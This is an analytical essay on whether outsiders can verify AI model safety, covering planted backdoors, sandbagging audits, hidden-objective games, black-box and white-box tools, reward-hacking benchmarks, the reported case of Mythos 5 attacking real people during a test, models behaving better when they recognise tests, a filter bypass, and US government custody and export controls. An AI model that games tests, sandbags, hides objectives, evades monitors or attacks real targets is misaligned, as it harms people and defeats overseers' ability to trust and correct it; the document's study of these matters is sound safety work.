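Outside tests can sometimes prove that a tightly confined system is safe. If a system accepts only a form with twenty yes-or-no boxes, there are 1,048,576 possible forms, and a custodian testing ten a second could try them all in about 29 hours. If the system always gives the same output for the same form, and officials can say which outputs are acceptable, the result is a proof and doesn't need the 3/*n* bound. Even Twin could not pass, because there would be no untested input on which it could differ. The forms would have to reach the system during the test exactly as they do in real use, with the same system prompt.

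For larger systems, Melo and colleagues suggest a filter that checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a safe default. This guarantees that every output satisfies the filter, but they don't solve the difficult problem of writing a filter that captures what people mean by harm. They also warn that the guarantee may disappear when a model runs in a loop as an agent, because the loop may never end. A fixed limit on the number of steps makes it possible again to determine whether the agent is safe, though possibly not in a practical amount of time.

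Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that a proof about one fixed system is not enough. If a system can rewrite itself, no general procedure can determine from its present certificate whether the next version will still be safe. Having a second AI supervise the first doesn't solve the problem, because the supervisor would need certifying too. On this view, a safety certificate can stay valid only if the system has stopped changing, and Gumbau Mezquita classes such a system as narrow AI.

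It seems odd to classify a model like Heron as narrow when, with frozen weights, it can still translate cables, write code and summarise a budget. A custodian can freeze the weights by not retraining them, but it also has to control the files and notes that the model reads. When the custodian wants a new version, it can try to verify that version separately. The theorem rules out a general method for doing this in advance, but not success in a particular case.

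Proving that a model is safe also faces two practical obstacles that don't depend on Turing's theorem. Nobody has a precise mathematical definition of a harmless answer to an open-ended question, and nobody can yet prove much about a network with hundreds of billions of weights.

### How likely is an unsafe twin?

These theorems prove that a model could pass every feasible test and still be unsafe, but not that training tends to produce such a model. To estimate how likely that is, an observer needs to know something about where the model came from.

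Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a hidden objective. The model then passes a set of tests that a safe model always passes and that a model with a hidden objective passes 80% of the time. The assessor should now put the chance at about 0.8%. In the situation covered by Santos-Grueiro's theorem, a model with a hidden objective behaves perfectly under test, so both kinds of model always pass and the chance stays at 1%.

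If the assessor can also read the training records, they can see what behaviour the developer rewarded and who could change the weights. Earlier checkpoints may show whether an odd tendency appeared and then disappeared from view. If a clean set of records is ten times as likely for a safe model as for one with a hidden objective, finding one lowers the chance of a hidden objective from 0.8% to less than 0.1%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how evidence about training can distinguish between two models that behave identically in tests. Most outsiders lack the developer's access to this evidence.

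Outsiders can detect changes to a model more easily if they have a second model for comparison. Suppose Heron keeps recommending the same supplier to the agency. The recommendation looks plausible, so a tester with only this version would need to know the market to find it suspicious. If the developer's original version spreads its recommendations evenly over five suppliers, a tester who can compare the two doesn't need to know the market. Twenty questions would probably be enough to show that something has changed.

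The claim that nobody can tell an unsafe model from a safe one by its outputs is ambiguous. It may mean that a tester with both models can find no difference, or only that a tester with one model cannot tell which kind it is. The second situation is much more common.

A tester can also compare a model with itself by giving it the same task with and without signs of a test. This can reveal evaluation awareness without a second model, but only if the tester thinks to vary the cues that the model responds to. Comparison cannot show which of two versions is safe or reveal a fault that both share, and the signature backdoor is designed so that comparison does not detect it.

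### The same answer for different reasons

If a model's outputs cannot show whether it is safe, the next step is to look at how it produces them. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), discusses this in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* Suppose a model predicts that a security camera will show happy people in a room. It may predict this because the people will be happy, or because somebody will have tampered with the camera. Christiano asks whether an inspector with full access to the model could always find out, in a reasonable amount of time, which of these mechanisms produced the prediction.

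The closest thing Christiano has to a hard case comes from arithmetic. The Fermat test checks whether a number *n* is prime by picking a smaller number *a*, multiplying *n* copies of *a* together, and dividing the result by *n*. If the remainder is *a*, the number passes. Every prime passes, but so does 561, which equals 3 × 11 × 17, whatever *a* the tester picks. Numbers like 561, called Carmichael numbers, pass because of a coincidence among their factors. Someone who saw only that a number had passed could not tell whether it passed because it was prime or because of such a coincidence.

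A better test, the Rabin–Miller test, also checks the intermediate steps. For 561 with *a* = 2, one step gives 67, and 67 × 67 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561. If *n* is prime, only the remainders 1 and *n* − 1 have squares that do this, so 561 is not prime. The final answer for 561 was the same as for a prime, but the intermediate step revealed the difference. White-box inspectors hope that a language model's intermediate computations will likewise reveal differences that its outputs don't show.

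However, mathematicians had the Fermat test long before they had the better ones. Training might similarly produce a model that relies on two different mechanisms, but no efficient way to tell which one is at work. If no such method existed, even a thorough understanding of the model would not help. A custodian who had every weight would then face much the same uncertainty as an outsider, and the model might contain no usable information about whether the camera footage was accurate.

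ARC had not found two clearly different mechanisms that were impossible to tell apart efficiently, and even the arithmetic case has good tests. Christiano did not take this as strong evidence that different mechanisms can always be told apart efficiently, partly because nobody had defined "different mechanisms" precisely enough to search properly for a counterexample. He put the chance at about 20% that some precise version of the claim is both true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering. If the claim is false, he thought, inspectors would need to rely on some more specific property of tampering, or make fooling the cameras harder than doing the real task.

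## How well have testers told safe models from unsafe ones?

To measure how often testers catch an unsafe model, researchers need a model whose flaws they already know, so they usually plant the flaws themselves. In an auditing game, one team trains a flaw into a model, and other teams try to find it without being told what it is. These games show how well testers find flaws that someone has built, but they can't settle whether an undetectable flaw is possible.

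The practice of deliberately training unsafe models became widely known through *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors that survived safety training, and found that training a model against its bad behaviour could hide the backdoor instead of removing it. Some of the same researchers later detected such backdoors with simple probes of the models' internal activity, but it is not yet known whether this works on models trained to deceive.

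### Finding a hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known game for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train a model using a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. The organisers first trained their model on documents describing errors that reward models supposedly make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also began to exploit errors that appeared only in the documents, which suggested that it had acquired a general objective of getting high scores from the reward model rather than a few separate habits. The organisers then trained it not to reveal this objective.

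Four teams investigated the model without knowing how the organisers had made it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the objective. Their evidence came from the training data, prompts that got around the model's training to keep quiet, and sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into pieces that people can often label. The fourth team could only send queries and didn't find the objective. Lamerton and Roger (2026) note in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that asking the model directly never revealed the objective under realistic conditions.

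This result is weaker evidence for white-box access than it looks, because the fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, and the game can't show which of the two it needed. The result also comes from only one team working on one model. Repeating the game with the same testers would have proved little, because they already knew the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) mention this drawback in *AuditBench* and replace the human testers with an AI agent that can repeat the search as often as they like.

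### Models that hide their ability

Testers also need to find out what a model can do, but a model may perform below its ability on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. A dangerous model that sandbags may end up with weaker safeguards than it needs.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), turned this problem into a game in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A red team prepared five models. Three were benign, and the team trained the other two, code-named Cedar and Oak, to underperform unless their input contained a particular trigger. A blue team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to work out which models had been trained to underperform.

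In this first phase, the blue team could read transcripts, try different prompts and probe the models' internal activity for signs of deception, but it could not retrain them. It classified one of five models correctly. It put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for every benign model, and it was confident that only Cedar was fit for deployment.

Coin tosses would do that badly about 19% of the time, so the score alone doesn't prove that the methods were worse than guessing. The reasons for the mistakes are more informative. Cedar's wrong answers closely resembled those of a genuinely weaker model, so its transcripts contained little evidence of sandbagging. The three benign models looked more suspicious. The red team had given two of them harmless quirks, such as using too many double negatives, and had padded the third, a small model called Yew, to look like a large one. Yew wasn't underperforming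 on purpose, but its scores were low for its apparent size, and the blue team put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95%.

The probes did better than the transcripts. They correctly pointed to deception in one of the sandbagging models across many tasks, but the double negatives also triggered them, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. The rules also favoured the probes, because the red team could train its models to defeat black-box methods but not white-box ones.

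In a second phase of 80 person-hours, the blue team could retrain the models, which recovered hidden ability much better. Training on a single correct worked answer to a test question restored a sandbagging model's full performance on that test. The blue team caught Cedar this way and cleared one of the benign models, but it also became less suspicious of Oak, and it ended up classifying two of the five models correctly. Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises, and the team ran out of time before it could retrain any model on those. Taylor and colleagues think the team would probably have caught Oak with more time.

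Retraining sometimes raised the benign models' scores too, so it is more reliable for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. This is acceptable for a custodian who only wants to know how capable its own model is, but not for a regulator who suspects a developer of hiding something, because an honest developer's model might also improve.

False alarms become a serious problem if sandbagging is rare. Suppose that ten models in 1,000 sandbag, and that a test catches eight of them but also flags 10% of the rest. It would flag 107 models, and 99 of them would not be sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues could not estimate real rates of this kind because they had only ten models across two games and one blue team.

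### Black-box and white-box tools compared

The game with five models was too small for a fair comparison of tools. Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test from 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to confess.

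The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every attempt with ten guesses. An attempt counted as a success if any of the guesses was right. That rule is generous, and an agency deciding whether to trust Heron could hardly adopt it.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Successful attempts |
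|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Control over how the model's text begins or who is speaking | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same control, with a helper model writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| A white-box tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best results came from black-box tools. One makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. It exposed a model that gave researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback and behaved normally with everyone else. The model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then tried claiming to work for various employers. With this tool, the investigator found the bias in 29 of 32 attempts, but it rarely did so through chat alone.

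White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the group of models that was easiest to audit, but lowered it by three or four points on models trained more heavily not to confess. Pushing models towards honesty made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. Sometimes a tool produced the right clue but the investigator didn't understand it, so a stronger investigator might get more out of the same tools.

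These results conflict less with the query-only team's failure in the first game than they seem to. Most of the best tools' advantage came from models whose training included documents describing the hidden behaviour. On the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and then had the tougher training, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and average success was 22.2%. "Black-box" access here also includes choosing the first words of the reply and making the model write the user's side of the conversation, which somebody using a commercial chatbot through its website can't do.

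Narrow flaws are even harder to detect. Lamerton and Roger trained three small open models to encourage harmful acts that would benefit one particular politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. The models did this in about 70% of conversations that met these conditions, but did it for other politicians in at most 1% of conversations.

The auditors tried five black-box techniques and examined 30 answers from each. They detected nothing when they knew only that a model might have a secret loyalty, or when they also knew which kind of user would trigger it. When they knew which politician the model favoured, detection rates ranged from 0% to 17%, depending on the technique and the model. Suspecting a particular beneficiary can therefore help an auditor, but only slightly.

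The training data was far more revealing. Lamerton and Roger gave another AI model random samples of the training conversations and asked it to rate how concerning they were. It picked out planted examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though less precisely than when they were more common. This suggests that lacking the data may have hurt the query-only team in the first game at least as much as lacking the weights. A government that receives only a model's weights would also lack the training data.

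### How closely do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

In every experiment so far, someone deliberately created the flaw. No one has a complete list of the flaws that arise naturally, so no one knows how many of them testers miss. The results apply to ordinary models only if planted flaws are about as hard to find as natural ones.

Planted flaws may be easier to detect than natural ones. Researchers usually install them with a short burst of training on one subject, and Minder and colleagues found earlier that this leaves readable traces in a model's internal activity. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that flaws which develop gradually throughout training may be more diffuse and harder to spot. Taylor and colleagues add that a model with its own aims might resist attempts to draw out its abilities, whereas their models only responded to a trigger.

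On the other hand, the red team in the sandbagging game was trying to fool the testers, as a malicious developer might, whereas ordinary training isn't meant to fool anyone. The red team also trained its models to underperform without reasoning about it first. A model that wrote out its reasons for doing badly on a test would be easier to catch, if the tester could see that reasoning.

How a flaw is planted also affects which tools seem to work. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined two published collections of "model organisms", the field's term for models with deliberately planted flaws. The training had damaged many of them. In one collection, the models scored 86% as high as the originals on ordinary conversation but only 47% as high on a measure of how natural their written reasoning looked. When Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models with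 a gentler method, most of the damage disappeared.

They then tried the logit lens, a white-box tool that reads a model's unfinished predictions from its middle layers. It improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. In the second collection, of 19 models, it also worked better on the less damaged ones. Experiments on damaged models may therefore make some white-box tools look weaker than they are, while the traces that Minder and colleagues describe make others look stronger. Nobody yet knows which effect is larger, so a figure like 58% is useful for comparing tools but a poor estimate of how often an audit of a commercial model would succeed.

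### Telling commercial models apart

Behavioural tests show large differences between commercial models that nobody has deliberately tampered with. On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan (2026), a safety company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, launched a public tracker with 17 such tests. One measures reward hacking, which means scoring well by cheating instead of doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

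A tester can easily tell the extremes apart. In five independent runs, Gemini 3.8 Flash would have a 99% chance of cheating at least once, and GPT-6.2 Astra would have a 4% chance. A tester would need about 340 independent runs of each model to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between Astra and Fable 5.2.

Gray Swan aims for a rate very close to zero because, as quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, agents have many opportunities to cheat each day in ordinary work. At 50 opportunities a day, a rate of 0.8% means an average of one dishonest act every two and a half days.

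Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and controls what it publishes, though it also does private evaluations for AI companies. It developed 12 of the 17 tests with Nvidia, but it doesn't seem to have favoured the company. One of Nvidia's models came last at resisting malicious instructions hidden in material it was processing. Attackers succeeded against it 94.3% of the time, compared with 2.3% for the best model.

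A second benchmark, CheatBench, ranks the models similarly but gives different rates. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, which created the benchmark, put the probability of cheating at 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 75% for Gemini and 78% for Grok. Gray Swan's figure for Opus 5.5 was 4.1%. A cheating rate therefore depends on both the model and the temptations in the test, and the rate alone doesn't show how strong those temptations were. A CheatBench researcher says that plain instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating.

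AISI found that all five of the leading models it examined cheated during cybersecurity tests. When it asked the models about the cheating afterwards, their answers described it as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI used another AI model to search the records for cheating and checked that model against examples people had found. Because the search may miss some cases, AISI treats the measured rates as lower bounds.

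A good result on one kind of test may not carry over to another. In Gray Swan's early results, GPT-6 Astra was among the models that cheated least, all of them below 10%. Yet AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the same model carried out forbidden attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The attacks were all simulated, and the filters that normally block such activity were switched off. The two findings are compatible, since a model that seldom cheats can still be reckless in a hacking exercise, but a buyer who saw only one of them would get the wrong impression.

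### Better behaviour or better test recognition?

Comparing models by their behavior works best if they all respond to a test in the same way. An investigation AISI published in October 2026 shows what happens when they might not.

During a cybersecurity test in July, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. To understand why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They gave the model a summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would do harm. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the researchers also edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person outside the test. The rate of attacks did not fall. The model often attacked in situations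 where it said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

In Anthropic's own replay, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs from one point in the record, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. That is a very clear difference by the standards of behavioural testing.

But AISI (2026) found that newer Claude models, which attacked less, more often said they were in a test. They may have attacked less because they were better trained, or because they recognised the tests and behaved well in them. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right.

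An invented example shows how much may depend on the answer. Suppose an old model attacks in 80% of runs. A new one attacks in 10%, but in three-quarters of its runs it says it is in a test. If it never attacks in those runs, it attacks in 40% of the others. The new model is still better than the old one, but outside tests it might attack four times as often as its overall rate of 10%.

Even that calculation takes the model's statements at face value. A model can respond to a cue it never mentions, or mention a test without the remark affecting what it does next. AISI acknowledges that a model's written reasoning isn't enough to establish what caused its actions.

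Test recognition also doesn't always improve behaviour. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated, and attacked them. If some models behave worse when they think they are being tested and others behave better, a tester can't correct all the results by the same amount. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. There is no similar rule for good behaviour, which could mean that the model is safe or that it recognised the test. To find out which, somebody has to change the cues or look at the model's record in real work, which the custodian has but most outsiders don't.

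Clean results can also be ambiguous because models refuse the task. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models, both versions of Claude, often refused to take part, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model would have sabotaged the work.

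### Should testers look inside, or at behaviour?

One response to these difficulties is to rely less on outputs. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, published by FAR.AI, argues that black-box monitoring has structural limits. A monitor has access only to the model's outputs, so a model with a secret goal that it always denies may leave no evidence. The monitor is also usually another AI model, which has to be both trustworthy and capable enough to understand what it is checking. White-box methods could avoid both problems by reading the model's internal representations.

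FAR.AI built several models to illustrate this. One always used the word "incidentally" in answers about physics. It denied having any hidden goal, even under aggressive questioning, unless the questioner supplied a password. This clearly shows that interrogation can fail. It is a weaker argument against watching what a model does, because the word appeared in every physics answer, and a tester could have noticed the habit by comparing those answers with the model's answers on history.

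Another of the models judged the safety of most answers accurately but always approved its own answers that helped with biological weapons. That is a good reason not to let a model check copies of itself. But this model correctly marked another model's answer to the same kind of question as unsafe, so a monitor unrelated to the model it checks might avoid this failure without examining that model's internals. FAR.AI's argument is stronger in the harder case, where the model is more capable than any monitor that people trust.

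Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* gives a different reason for doubt. Suppose a probe fires suspiciously whenever a model works on safety research, but nobody can point to anything bad the model has done. Redwood Research thinks a company is unlikely to withdraw a valuable product on such evidence, even if the theory behind the probe is sound. Evidence can persuade people to do something expensive only if it rests at some point on behaviour they can understand.

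The sandbagging game supports this. The blue team were specialists who had run the probes themselves, yet they didn't act on a correct warning. An official or a judge who had never seen a probe would presumably be harder to convince. Such caution has some basis, since the probes also raised false alarms.

Redwood Research does see uses for internal methods. They can lead testers to an input on which the model plainly misbehaves, or help explain behavior that people have already seen. Employees who believe the evidence can also take precautions that require little effort, and researchers can use a good detector to study which kinds of training remove the problem. The risk is that a tester who searches hard enough might find an input that makes any model look bad.

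One result from *AuditBench* shows how the two kinds of evidence can work together. Some of the models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to particular laws. On one such model, the investigator identified this in one of 16 attempts using chat alone. A sparse autoencoder then picked up internal activity related to AI governance and criticism of government, which prompted the investigator to ask about AI policy until the bias appeared in the answers. With this help, the investigator succeeded in eight of 16 attempts. Looking inside the model was useful but not essential, since black-box tools with a helper model succeeded in 15 of 16.

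FAR.AI and Redwood Research disagree less than they seem to, because they mostly address different questions. Redwood Research asks what would convince people that a model is dangerous, and a single repeatable act may be more convincing than any number of probe readings. FAR.AI wants grounds for confidence that a model is safe. Good behaviour alone can't provide them if an unsafe model could behave the same way in every test. Internal evidence might, but the games give little reason to think that today's tools are reliable enough, particularly when someone has tried to make them give false results.

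For an outsider, the practical difference between prompting a model and probing its internals is whether others can repeat the finding. A tester who discovers that a certain prompt makes Heron lie can publish the prompt, and everyone with access to the public service can try it. People who don't have the weights can do little with a probe reading. If an embedded assessor finds a fault by inspecting Heron's internals, a prompt that exposes the same fault would let far more people check it. This works only while Heron is available to query. Outsiders can't run either test on the agency's copy, which is on a classified network.

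## What changes when a government holds the model or decides who may use it?

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designs nuclear weapons, runs an OpenAI model on its own supercomputer, a real counterpart to Heron's classified copy. Other parts of the US government buy commercial models as a service on classified networks. In June 2026, officials controlled who could use two of Anthropic's models, though the government held neither. These arrangements give a government very different powers and produce different evidence about whether a model is safe.

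### A copy at Los Alamos

OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* (January 2025) describes a plan for OpenAI and Microsoft to install o1 or a related reasoning model on Venado, a supercomputer that Los Alamos would share with the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories. By late August Venado was on a classified network and running o3, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). An outsider can't be sure that o3 is the only model there, since the National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025) refers to "o-series" models in the plural.

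Venado runs the model on its own chips, so the laboratory's machines must hold a copy of the weights. Whether the staff may retrain the model or inspect its internals presumably depends on the contract. The training history belongs to OpenAI.

This is about as favorable to outsiders as classified custody gets. OpenAI had released o3 to the public four months earlier, so anyone could query a model of the same name and expect much of what they found to apply at Los Alamos. But companies retire old models, and the laboratory could keep using o3 after the public loses access to it.

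Los Alamos National Laboratory mainly needs to know whether the model helps with national security research. Its physicists can check many answers against experiments. This tests accuracy rigorously but reveals little about hidden objectives, because a model with such an objective could still answer every physics question correctly. The staff do have some experience with safety work, as the lab reports earlier projects with OpenAI that improved AI safety and assessed o1's reasoning.

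### Commercial models on classified networks

An agency that buys a model as a service may never control the weights. The company can keep maintaining the model while the users, prompts and documents stay secret. Anthropic's Claude Gov is one example. OpenAI also has a contract to provide AI services on the Defense Department's classified systems, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank.

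More such contracts are likely. On 5 June 2026 President Trump issued a memorandum, NSPM-11, directing agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that agencies must also ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Officials with clearances could test for those qualities on the agency's real work, which outsiders can't do, but the public would learn at most whether the systems passed.

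The best-known dispute over military use of these models concerned what customers may do with them rather than how the models behave. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government retaliated by putting the company on a national security blacklist (The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI signed its own contract a day after the government acted against Anthropic. A contract can forbid a use, but the company may be unable to tell whether a customer on a classified network complies. The model keeps its trained refusals on that network, but agencies may ask for a version that refuses less, such as Claude Gov.

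### Early access under Executive Order 14409

A government can also influence a model's release without running the model for its own work. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets up a procedure for this. Officials first develop a classified benchmark to measure what AI models can do in cybersecurity. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then consults other officials and decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

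A developer can ask for this decision while a model is under development. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. All of this is voluntary, and the order explicitly creates no power to require a licence.

Thirty days is long for outside testing, since testers have had less than a week with some models. But the review period comes before the release to partners, not before the company starts using the model, so it could come too late to prevent theft or harm from internal use.

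The Congressional Research Service also notes that major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks. The order does not define a covered frontier model. It also continues a shift from AI safety, which includes whether a model's aims match human values, towards security against outside threats such as cyberattacks. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump rescinded, gave more weight to safety.

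This focus limits what the benchmark can show. Suppose one model is very good at hacking but reliably follows its instructions, while another is mediocre at hacking but secretly falsifies safety research. The NSA would designate the first and might never look at the second. That makes sense for preparing hospitals and banks for new kinds of cyberattack, but a model's falling below the threshold doesn't mean officials have found it safe.

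A low score suggests that the model could do only limited damage by hacking, unless the model deliberately underperformed. It is very weak evidence about the model's aims, because a model with a hidden objective could get the same score as one without.

The advantage of classifying the benchmark is that developers can't train their models on the questions. But independent researchers then can't check whether the questions measure what officials think they measure.

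### The June export controls

Ten days after signing the order, the administration took a much blunter measure. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and its less filtered counterpart, Mythos 5, on 9 June, and on the evening of 12 June it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, and faced criminal and civil penalties for doing so without one.

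The rule covered foreigners inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might use the models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter did not give the specific evidence, and officials had described the problem to the company only verbally. The evidence turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's filters and got the model to find software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

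Anthropic repeated the work and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the bypass revealed a gap in the filters but none of the abilities that made Mythos 5 unusual. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it named the models and the task, which made the conclusion easier for others to check.

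A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release. Three days after the release, the government blocked it. Official approval therefore did little to settle even the narrow question of whether people could misuse the model for hacking.

In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter offered no exemption for Fable 5. For a few days, therefore, the version with fewer safeguards was back in use while the one with more was still unavailable. This order makes sense if the danger depends on who uses a model, because the government knew who the partners were, but not if it depends on the weights, which are the same in both versions.

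Lutnick lifted all the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. According to Lutnick's letter, quoted in Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*, Anthropic's side of the deal was to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

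The legal basis remains doubtful. Governments designed export controls for goods, software and technical information that cross a border. Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the weights of leading American models stay in the country while customers abroad use them through the cloud. Export lawyers usually treat this remote access as outside the rules. The Commerce Department would have had a stronger legal case if Anthropic had been shipping the weights abroad.

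OpenAI faced a milder version of this. It limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request but said such a process should not become the long-term default, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." The administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch in July.

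### The unpublished framework

The White House says it met the 1 August deadline for the voluntary framework, but it had not published the framework when CBS News reported on it in September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the UK's AI Security Institute, one of the few outside bodies that tests unreleased American models, could lose access to them.

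Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. The group's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) announced a lawsuit against four agencies on 1 September. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argues that the records will lose their value within weeks because new models are already going through the secret review.

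The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October the government told the group that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. It had to provide an index, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises.

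The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. The government identifies another seven-page record, a draft executive order from May, as the record on its legal authority. The other 28 records are messages, nearly all emails, telling AI companies which partners may have early access to a covered model. The government says releasing some of this material could gravely damage national security, and that the partners' names come from confidential customer lists. By 6 November Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these reasons.

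The first message about partners in the index is from 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were clearing partners before they had finished the rules for doing so. This supports the Center for American Progress's argument that the government had in effect begun to license models. We can't tell from the index whether officials chose the partners well, or whether they tested anything besides hacking.

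By December the administration was also asking companies about their models' behaviour. On 3 December its AI task force met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed an AI accord with the government. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that by the end of the month each company agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and that the companies are to announce a process for controls that monitor models' alignment and prevent them from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027. These measures come much closer to testing a model's aims than the June order did, though outsiders will benefit only if the auditors publish what they find.

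| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | What the arrangement mainly tests | What outsiders can go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 at Los Alamos | OpenAI and the laboratory | Usefulness for research | Their own tests of the public o3, while it lasts |
| Commercial services on classified networks | Usually the company | Usefulness for classified work | General statements by the company or agency |
| Review under Executive Order 14409 | The developer | Cyber capability | Which models come out, and when |
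| June export controls | Anthropic | Whether Fable 5's filters prevent misuse for hacking | Anthropic's account and official letters |
| December accord | The developers | Internal controls, including on alignment | Whatever the companies and auditors publish |

### What silence is worth

Sealing a system inside a government facility changes what an absence of bad news means. Suppose an observer starts at even odds that a system is safe, and that a safe system gets through a year without a public incident 99% of the time. An unsafe system on a public website would stay clean only 20% of the time, because users complain and journalists investigate. (All the figures in this calculation are invented.) After a clean year, the chance that the public system is safe is

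0.99 / (0.99 + 0.20) ≈ 83%

In a sealed facility, an unsafe system might stay clean 97% of the time. After a clean year, the chance that the sealed system is safe is

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.97) ≈ 50.5%

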